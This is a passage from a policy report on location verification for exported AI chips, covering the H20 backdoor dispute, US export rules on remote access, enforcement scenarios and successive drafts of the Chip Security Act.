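*5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip with enforcement built in, says landmark schemes and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence produce "just a report". These systems leave any action to the exporter, regulator or inspector. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also treats location verification separately from offline licensing, in which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working normally.

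Critics doubt that governments would require only reporting. O'Grady notes that the 2025 Senate bill told the Commerce and Defense departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. He sees this as a step towards a kill switch, which would shut a chip down remotely. Supporters reply that the Act rules out requiring kill switches.

Some of the critics' suspicion is reasonable. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might eventually use other on-chip mechanisms to lock or slow chips in restricted places. Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would also go beyond reporting. But a signed reply doesn't let anyone stop the chip that sent it. That would require new firmware or hardware.

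### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. A *backdoor* is a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China about two weeks earlier.

The regulator gave two reasons in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025): American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The quoted statement doesn't describe any flaw found in an H20. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

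Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued this at greater length and also rejected US calls for hardware kill switches, which it said would be "a gift to hackers". It noted that hospitals, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems all use its GPUs, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

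The post does not reject all tracking. Nvidia wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", a line the CAIS Action Fund now quotes in support of location checks. Fleet Intelligence fits that description as long as customers can refuse it. It will fit less well once Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use it, though a neocloud's administrator can still stop the program without stopping the GPU.

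The dispute shows that talk of tracking in Washington could cause trouble for Nvidia abroad, even though the Act had not become law. It is not evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments, which probably made the trouble worse. But Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says China has used US export controls to justify large investments in domestic chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

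### What a location check reveals about customers

A delay-based check shows the landmark's operator which chip replied, when, from which network address and how long it took. One reply reveals little, but a year of replies could show how many GPUs Straits Cloud runs in Kuala Lumpur, when it bought more and when it switched some off. Its competitors would find this useful, and so might a foreign intelligence service.

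The replies would not reveal Mei's name, her patient records or the work she is doing, though someone with Straits Cloud's customer records might be able to connect her to a particular GPU.

According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, delay-based checks can confirm a location "without sending any additional data". The checks don't send customers' files, but the timing and address of the reply are information too. The CAIS Action Fund argues more convincingly that data centres already monitor each GPU's power use and temperature, and that power use can reveal when a company is training a model. Nvidia promotes this kind of monitoring. But a company that is happy to collect these readings for itself may not want to share them.

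The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Act, says companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), so officials could see the records of a neocloud that had done nothing wrong. Those records can include a server's latitude and longitude, which is much more detail than an export officer needs to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia.

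A verifier could instead report to the officer only whether each chip had passed. It could delete the measurements for chips that passed and keep those for chips that failed, which an investigator would need. It could also replace serial numbers with random identifiers that only the manufacturer could match to customers. It would still need to distinguish one chip from another, because otherwise a single GPU in Kuala Lumpur could respond to the checks for all 1,000.

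CSET's idea of a certified third-party verifier would help with privacy as well as conflicts of interest. The verifier would see the reply times but not the sales contracts, Nvidia would know the customers but not see every reply, and BIS would hear about failures. This protection would depend on the three not pooling their records, and a US court might order an American verifier to hand over its records. A foreign defence ministry might prefer a verifier in its own country, but then BIS would have to trust that verifier.

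Checking what a chip is doing would be much more intrusive than checking where it is. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, warned in March 2026 that the latest version of the Act raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he says that even hinting at reports on customers' computing tasks would worry buyers in friendly countries. He is probably right, and such reports would also conflict with the purpose of confidential computing. But a regulator can check a chip's location without monitoring its workload, so this objection doesn't apply to location checks.

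### Lost sales or faster licences?

The American semiconductor industry made about three-quarters of its sales outside the United States in 2023, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (Flynn, 2026), given to the Senate Banking Committee. Even a small loss of trust among foreign buyers could therefore be expensive.

ITI fears that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". ITI (2025) wrote to congressional leaders that there were "strong indications" that the Act would make American companies less competitive in this way, but the letter gives no survey, lost order or sales estimate as evidence. Some of ITI's 80 member companies, which include chipmakers and cloud providers, would have to pay for the checks or explain them to customers.

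Flynn's testimony offers a little more evidence. He argues that a mandate would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control", and points to a European Union proposal to assess whether Europe depends too much on foreign cloud services. He says fear of an American "kill switch" prompted the proposal. The proposal shows that some foreign governments already distrust American technology, but not that a location check would make them buy different chips. Flynn calls allies' concerns about American technology "unfounded".

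CSIS draws a comparison with the F-35, an American fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because they worry that the US could control the jet through its software. Rising costs and a wish for more independence also influenced them, so it's hard to say how much the software mattered. A fighter that depends on American software is also a more serious worry than a GPU that reports its rough location.

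Switching to Chinese chips would be expensive for now. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's. He expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. A buyer who switched would need several times as many chips to do the same work, and probably more electricity and space. The CAIS Action Fund adds that China can't yet make enough chips to meet world demand. Both groups want the Act to pass, but a large performance gap would make a sudden mass switch unlikely. A government could still buy some Chinese chips to reduce its dependence on the United States.

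Tracking could also hurt sales by making American chips more expensive or slower. O'Grady and CSIS both say it could increase power use and reduce performance. These are fair concerns about a hardened chip, but a software check needs no extra components, and its estimated cost is too small to noticeably affect the price of a GPU.

Supporters of the Act predict that tracking would increase exports. In a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by Sen. Tom Cotton's office (2026), the bill's lead sponsors wrote that new methods to prevent diversion could "open new markets". The CAIS Action Fund argues that officials who can't tell where chips go have to choose between restricting sales to a whole region and tolerating smuggling. Location checks would give them a reason to approve more sales to buyers they trust.

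That reasoning is plausible, but BIS would have to act on it. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that BIS specify in advance which security features would qualify a chip for lighter restrictions. Without such a commitment, a buyer could accept tracking and still wait just as long for a licence. No public data yet compare approval times for tracked and untracked chips.

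Richard Rudometkin, the reseller who would adopt Fleet Intelligence to help his customers get approval, seemed more worried about the licences than the tracking. His customers in Malaysia must now deal with new US licensing rules. He told Martin that honest buyers who had already passed background checks faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and that the effect on business was still "to be determined". He is only one seller, but he has a direct interest in not driving customers away.

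Sales to China are weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react to tracking features. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. A government that wants to promote its own chipmakers can block American chips with or without tracking features.

Some of Nvidia's customers chose Fleet Intelligence while it was optional, so they accept monitoring when it also helps them maintain their machines. The new requirement for foreign neoclouds could provide better evidence if Nvidia or BIS published how orders and licence times changed. Even then, steady orders would not prove that customers were happy with tracking, because many have no comparable chip to buy instead.

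## How would hardware evidence fit the export rules now in force?

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. Hardware evidence can establish what a chip is and roughly where it is, but it shows very little about who is using it or why. A rule BIS adopted in November 2026 makes the user matter much more.

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover advanced AI chips made abroad as well as in the United States, because making the chips depends on American technology. A B200 shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to the EAR.

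### Which chips, and which countries

BIS puts advanced AI chips in export control category 3A090 and the boards and computers that contain them in 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the main thresholds in terms of *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

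A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in 3A090.a, the stricter part of the category. The H100, H200 and B200 are far above that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in 3A090.a if its TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. Without this density test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. A second part, 3A090.b, covers chips that are somewhat slower or less dense.

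Exports of these chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5) need a licence. On 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also restored earlier licence requirements for two other groups of countries, which include Vietnam and the Gulf states.

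Exporters to the five newly added countries do not need a destination-based licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, but they must report the shipment. An American cloud company could therefore import B200s into Kuala Lumpur without this licence, but Straits Cloud, the imaginary Malaysian company, could not.

The change matters for tracking even if BIS approves most of the applications. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and had paperwork that appeared valid. Neither destination required a licence at the time. A licence gives BIS a named buyer and a stated purpose before the chips leave. BIS can also make hardware evidence a condition of the licence.

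### H200s for China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export chips like these to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

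Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- Exports can't delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.
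- The applicant must list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through an American laboratory on their way to China. This detour lets the US government charge a 25% tariff, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Tang and Tran also cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s.

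Serial numbers could help BIS check the 50% limit by letting it compare lists of the units that went to each country. Attestation could show that a chip in a Chinese data centre was the same model as the laboratory's sample and had started with the same firmware. A location check could help show that the chip had stayed near the licensed site, though regulators would find it hard to protect landmark servers inside China.

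None of this would show whether the buyer was letting the Chinese military use the chips. Tang and Tran expect end use inside China to be very difficult to verify, because buyers can hide behind shell companies and the line between commercial and military work is blurred. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of each applicant's certification, but it has little power to make a company in Shenzhen show its records.

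### A Chinese company in Malaysia

Since November 2023, the EAR have required a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the chips are going somewhere else. After the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, some companies became unsure whether this requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

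Under the H200 policy, a Chinese company that wants H200s for its data centre in Shenzhen can get case-by-case review, but if it wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence. A perfect location check on the subsidiary's chips would confirm that they were in Kuala Lumpur, where the company is less likely to get permission to have them.

To enforce this rule, an official needs to know who owns the buyer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters in high-risk cases collect the names of directors and major shareholders, the percentage each parent company owns, and the addresses where the chips will run. Exporters would then compare the names with US blacklists, including the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need a licence for specified goods. Automated services can do much of this work, but they may miss the real owner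 if their corporate records are incomplete.

A related rule would extend some of these restrictions to affiliates of companies on the blacklists, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspended it until 10 January 2027. The suspension doesn't affect the separate rule for companies with headquarters in China.

### What each kind of evidence would prove

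| What the rule depends on | Serial number | Attestation | Location check | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Lets the maker look up the model | Proves the model and firmware | Nothing | The chip's performance figures |
| Destination | Links the unit to a shipment or licence | Proves that a genuine chip is replying | Can show that the chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | Shipping records for chips that are switched off |
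| Headquarters of the buyer | May identify the first buyer | Nothing | Nothing | Ownership records and sales contracts |
| Remote customer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Rental contracts, payments and access records |
| Purpose of the work | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Customer declarations and records of use |

The evidence is most useful together. If Straits Cloud's licence listed 1,000 B200s by serial number and by the identifier in each chip's attestation report, a fast signed reply would link a specific chip near Kuala Lumpur to that licence.

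### What a seller has to know

Many of the EAR's restrictions depend on what the seller knows. The legal definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

BIS publishes a list of *red flags*, or warning signs that an order may be going to the wrong place. Examples include an order that doesn't fit the customer's business, a freight company listed as the final destination, and a customer who declines routine installation or maintenance. The seller has to look into any red flag before going ahead.

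Sellers also can't "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach them. A company would break this rule if it told its sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they planned to use the chips.

It is less clear whether a seller has to look for new information. A server builder that has never had location data probably isn't self-blinding by not building a tracking system. But once Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia will receive their inventory data in the ordinary course of business, and consciously disregarding signs of diversion in that data could count as knowledge.

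Tracking could strengthen the knowledge standard without changing its wording. It could also give a careful seller some protection, because a year of valid replies would be evidence that the seller had no reason for suspicion. The protection would be weaker if the seller knew its customers could easily fake the replies.

### Invoices and inventories

The EAR already require exporters to keep many types of records, including the export documents, correspondence, contracts, notes and financial records listed in BIS's *§ 762.2 Records to be retained*. Companies generally have to keep them for five years and produce them when BIS asks. The duty can also apply to people outside the United States.

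§ 762.2 doesn't require an *inventory log*, a record of which chips are in a building and when they arrive or leave. An exporter can keep an accurate invoice for 1,000 GPUs without knowing how many are still in the customer's racks. If the customer emailed a signed inventory, the exporter would probably have to keep the email as correspondence, but § 762.2 doesn't require the customer to send an inventory.

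BIS has required inventory logs in one programme, for *validated end users* (VEUs). A VEU is a customer that BIS has checked in advance and that can receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended this status to data centres in certain countries, to make exports to them quicker and more reliable. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these data centres must in return keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

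The programme's status is uncertain. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule changed the programme in January 2025, adding security obligations due to start a year later. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. BIS's summary of the rescission doesn't mention ending the 2024 programme, and Avellar and Grunewald still described the programme's reporting duties as current in August 2026. The original version therefore probably survives, but a data centre would need BIS to confirm this before relying on it.

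The programme is still a useful model. BIS could require the same logs from every buyer that needs a licence, or extend the record-keeping rules to cover all large data centres with controlled chips. Attestation would make the logs harder to fake, though a regulator would want checks more often than every six months.

### A chip that stays in Malaysia

Suppose Straits Cloud keeps all 1,000 of its B200s in Kuala Lumpur and rents some of them to an AI company in Hangzhou, China, which uses them to train a model. The serial numbers would still match the export records, the GPUs would produce valid attestation reports, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would receive fast replies.

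Before November 2026, the EAR generally allowed this kind of remote access. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because no controlled equipment or software changed hands. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Even then, Avellar and Grunewald note, Americans could need a licence to help train a model for a company from a D:5 country if they knew the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

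The November rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP.

A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is equal to about 333 B200s, or 760 H100s. Whether Straits Cloud needs a licence depends on how many it rents out:

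| B200s rented to the Hangzhou company | Total TPP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.2 million | No |
| 300 | 10.8 million | No |
| 400 | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 1,000 | 36 million | Yes |

If Straits Cloud imported the GPUs for Malaysian customers and later rented 400 to the Hangzhou company, it would need a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already over the limit before the rule was published have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for an online shop or videos for a social network.

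McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, a report for NPR, describes the rule as closing a loophole, but it does so only for large customers. BIS (2026) says the aim was to bring the protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, but a Chinese company still needs no licence to rent 300 B200s in Malaysia, though it would need one to own a single B200 there.

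A customer could also split its work. BIS counts *linked data centres* together if they share resources and operate as a unified whole, so Straits Cloud couldn't avoid the limit by putting 200 of the 400 rented GPUs in a connected building in Johor. But the Hangzhou company might rent 300 B200s from each of three unrelated cloud providers. Tang and Tran report a similar concern from a working group of specialists, who thought thresholds might have to be ten times lower to catch work spread across ten clusters. Lowering the thresholds would mean monitoring ordinary customers more closely.

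It is also unclear whether the rule counts Chinese customers separately or together. If Straits Cloud rents 200 B200s to a company in Hangzhou and 200 to an unrelated one in Beijing, it provides 14.4 million TPP to Chinese companies but 7.2 million to each. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies" and advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and may settle the point afterwards.

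Location checks can't help with any of this. An investigator would need the rental contract, the bills, and logs showing which GPUs the customer could use. Cloud companies usually have these because they charge by use. Avellar and Grunewald propose *compute provisioning audits*, in which an auditor compares each customer's bills with records of the machines assigned to it.

They suggest estimating the total number of calculations a customer has made by multiplying the peak speed of one chip, the number of chips, the time they ran, and the fraction of their capacity in use. The November limit uses TPP, which measures how fast the chips can calculate, not how many calculations they have done. An auditor checking the limit would first count how many GPUs the customer could use at once. A year's total would not show whether the customer had used 100 GPUs all year or 1,200 for a month.

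Attestation could still help count the GPUs a customer uses. If the customer's contract listed 300 GPUs by their identifiers, an auditor could compare the list with the access logs to check whether the customer had used others. But Straits Cloud controls the logs, and confidential computing would hide what the GPUs were running. An auditor would probably have to rely on the customer's documents to test a claim that they were running a recommender system.

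Some of Megaspeed's chips are suspected of having gone to China, and McQue reports suspicions that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to others.

### From a missed reply to a prosecution

Suppose instead that 200 of the B200s have secretly gone to Shenzhen. BIS had licensed all 1,000 for use in Kuala Lumpur, on condition that each GPU replied to a landmark once a month, and in May 200 of them don't reply. BIS is not publicly known to have imposed such a condition, but Avellar and Grunewald say it could make verification a condition of export.

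The exporter inquires first, and Straits Cloud says that the GPUs are in storage while it repairs a cooling system. That could be true, but 200 missed replies are a red flag, so the exporter should hold the next shipment until it has an answer. It might pick 20 of the missing GPUs at random and ask Straits Cloud to connect them within two days. If their replies come from a Malaysian internet address but take 45 milliseconds, the storage explanation becomes much less plausible, though the exporter still can't tell where the GPUs are.

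BIS could then carry out an *end-use check*, an official visit to see whether the goods are where they should be. In Kuala Lumpur, the inspector finds 25 eight-GPU servers with the right labels, but none of them starts. The exporter and BIS now have strong evidence that 200 GPUs are missing. The EAR also forbid anyone to service a controlled item if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur, so the exporter could not lawfully repair the missing GPUs.

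BIS doesn't have to wait for a criminal conviction to suspend or revoke the licence, refuse new ones, or propose Straits Cloud for the Entity List. It can also impose civil penalties on a foreign company, though collecting the money may be difficult if the company has no assets or business in the United States. The other 800 GPUs in Kuala Lumpur would keep working, because losing a licence has no effect on the hardware.

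A prosecution needs much more evidence, because the Justice Department would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person wilfully broke the law. The landmark's records could show when each GPU last replied from near Kuala Lumpur, which would help investigators work out when it left. They wouldn't show who ordered the move or what that person knew, so prosecutors would also look for messages, payments, shipping documents and witnesses.

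In the Super Micro case, for example, Willy Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes. That may be more useful against the other defendants than any serial number. Prosecution can also be slow. Wally Liaw is due in court in May 2027, two years after many of the servers allegedly went to China, and Steven Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

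Courts may also exclude evidence, as a judge did with key evidence in one of the five cases that EconoTimes reviewed. A verifier that expected its records to be used in court would need to keep the original signed replies and document who could change the database.

### Can BIS follow up?

BIS has only several hundred employees, and they handle many controlled products besides AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald say that outdated technology and a small budget already make enforcement difficult.

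Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took 280,000 AI chips into China in 2025. At an illustrative price of $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $7 billion, more than 15 times the $450 million the administration requested for BIS for fiscal 2027. BIS doesn't need to match the smugglers' spending, but it can't investigate every chip by hand.

The new licence requirements will give BIS more applications to review, and tracking would add alerts. If BIS tracked a million chips and 1% missed a reply each month, it would have 10,000 missed replies a month to explain. Many would come from a few buildings, since a network fault affects every machine on that network, and exporters could deal with most of the missed replies. BIS could then concentrate on data centres where hundreds of chips had stopped replying and the owner had no convincing explanation.

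Tang and Tran's working group also saw location checks mainly as a way to decide where to look. Members said early systems could locate a chip to within a few hundred miles, which is too coarse near some borders but good enough to pick out many suspicious chips. A list of the 20 most suspicious data centres would help a small agency more than a million unsorted measurements.

Officials also have to act on what they find, and better hardware evidence would make inaction harder to excuse but wouldn't prevent it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled a chip diversion investigation involving Nvidia, and that House Democrats have asked for records about an inquiry in Singapore.

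### Malaysia and Singapore

BIS needs the host government's cooperation to carry out an end-use check abroad, and US authorities usually need that government's help to obtain company records or arrest a suspect. BIS has some leverage under a policy from October 2022. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can start the process of adding the company to the Entity List.

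In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country, or transshipping or moving them through it, required a permit. If Straits Cloud sent 200 B200s to Shenzhen without a permit, it would break Malaysian law as well as American law, and Malaysian customs officers would have their own reason to investigate. The rule doesn't cover renting the chips to a Chinese customer, because the chips stay in Malaysia.

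Singapore's government has said it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it expects companies to follow them where they apply and won't tolerate deception. In February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Evidence that a chip had left its declared address could support such a charge by suggesting that the buyer's statement was false.

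Singapore is reviewing the new US licence requirement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). BIS has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chip exports. The warning may encourage cooperation, but it might also make governments less willing to let American officials collect data from their companies.

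In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Local prosecutors can call witnesses and seize records without waiting for an American request.

A remote check needs less foreign help than an inspection. A landmark server in Singapore can time replies from a GPU in Kuala Lumpur without an American officer entering Malaysia, as long as the operator lets the GPU reply. If the replies stop, somebody still has to visit the building, probably with the Malaysian government's permission.

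## What would the Chip Security Act require?

BIS could already make a location check a condition of an export licence. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect diversion for nearly all advanced data-centre AI chips that go abroad. The first bills, in May 2025, called for location verification on the chip. Later versions would also let Commerce accept inspections, so a chipmaker might be able to comply without changing its products.

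### From two bills to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced S. 1705 in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 3447, a week later. By February 2026 Cotton's bill had ten cosponsors, four of them Democrats, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of Huizenga's bill in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

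Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it has a much better chance of passing than one that stands alone (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that senior senators planned to include the Act in the Senate's defence bill. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

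The two chambers then had to agree on one text. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the chip measures needed, shortly before opening the hearing with Jensen Huang. On 8 December, Representative Mike Rogers released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill has more than 4,000 pages, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and could go to a House vote as soon as that week. As of 8 December, neither chamber had voted on this text.

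Four days before the release, Faisal wrote that the Act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted in June for the House defence bill, contains a full version of the Act. Negotiators had five months to change its clauses before December, so it is only a guide to the December provisions, whose wording may differ.

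| | May 2025 bills | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | A mechanism that verifies the chip's location | A mechanism that reliably shows whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | Audits, company statements, location signals and others | The same |
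| Who chooses the method | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, which may vary it by region and company |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report diversion | Required | Required | Optional for Commerce |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate | Within two years; Commerce may then require them | Within two years; Commerce may then require them |
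| Central record of chips | Optional | Optional | Optional |

### Which chips the Act covers

The 2025 bills covered chips and computers in export categories 3A090 and 4A090, along with some related categories. The June amendment covers the same two categories, plus products that contain or match such chips but that BIS classifies elsewhere, for example because they have encryption features. H100s, H200s and B200s are covered.

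The amendment exempts anything that its maker didn't design or market for data centres, as well as ordinary processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. The RTX 4090, the gaming card that Chinese workshops rebuild, would probably be exempt.

The requirement would apply to exports to every foreign country, including allies that exporters can ship to without a licence. A B200 in Britain would need a mechanism, though Commerce could choose a less demanding one than in Malaysia. The requirement would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to foundries such as TSMC unless they also design the chips.

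The duty begins when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that has been running in Kuala Lumpur since 2024 would not need a mechanism until its owner sold it or sent it abroad. The Act would cover existing chips only gradually, and its effect on chips already in China would depend on smugglers choosing to comply.

### Could inspections alone be enough?

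Inspecting chips after export would probably not have satisfied the 2025 bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have had Commerce require each chip "to be outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before it left for a foreign country. The definition of a mechanism included physical ones, so a lawyer might have argued that a seal or a tracker qualified, but a visit six months later would hardly count as outfitting a chip.

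The later texts say only that a mechanism must "secure" the chip, and they define mechanisms much more broadly. The June amendment lists four kinds:

- *Audits or inventories*, done periodically at the site approved for the end user.
- *Company statements* that all the chips are accounted for.
- *Location signals*, in which a trusted landmark server checks the chip through secure software or firmware.
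- *Other methods*, alone or in combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

So inspections could be enough, but only if Commerce agreed, and exporters couldn't just pick the cheapest method on the list. Commerce could accept yearly audits from one company and demand location signals from another, or require both from a company in a high-risk country.

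The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", must come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. The American company must certify that it has continuous, secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. Microsoft could plausibly do this for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a server builder that sells its machines could not, because it gives up control of the chips.

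The Act is less clear about what a foreign company would have to show. Commerce could decide that Straits Cloud, the imaginary Malaysian company, was reliable enough to make its own statements, but the condition about continuous control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce would have to fill that gap, or a foreign cloud company might face a looser test than an American one.

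### When would a company have to report a missing chip?

The 2025 bills would have required a licensed exporter to report promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was not at the location given in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. A company that didn't look for such information might never obtain it.

The March text dealt with this weakness by requiring a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would eventually have to explain a chip that stopped replying, even without evidence that it had moved.

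The June amendment has nearly the same clause, but Commerce's final rule "may" include the reporting duty, whereas the March text, which Rehman quotes, required the rule to include it. This small change matters more than some of the longer deadlines. If the rule leaves the duty out, a company that learns 200 chips have stopped replying would not be obliged by the Act to tell BIS.

The later texts are also narrower in one respect. They ask whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, which the June amendment defines as a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. The 2025 bills asked whether the chip was where the licence said it would be. Suppose that an American exporter has a licence to send 1,000 B200s to Straits Cloud in Kuala Lumpur:

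| What happens to 200 of the B200s | Report under the 2025 bills? | Report under the June amendment, if Commerce includes the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| They go to Shenzhen and stop replying | Only once the exporter has credible information | Yes, after time to check for a fault |
| They go into storage in Kuala Lumpur and stop replying | No | Yes, unless another check can account for them |
| They go to Bangkok without permission | Yes, once the exporter has credible information | Not if the check still rules out China and other destinations of concern |
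| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur buys them | Yes, once the exporter has credible information | No, because they are still in Malaysia |

The March version of the duty would probably catch more smuggling to China, since smugglers try to keep credible information away from the exporter. It would also produce more false alarms. The 2025 version would be more useful for enforcing the rules on who owns a chip. Commerce could combine the two versions. The unauthorised sale in the last row could break existing export rules even if this Act didn't require a report.

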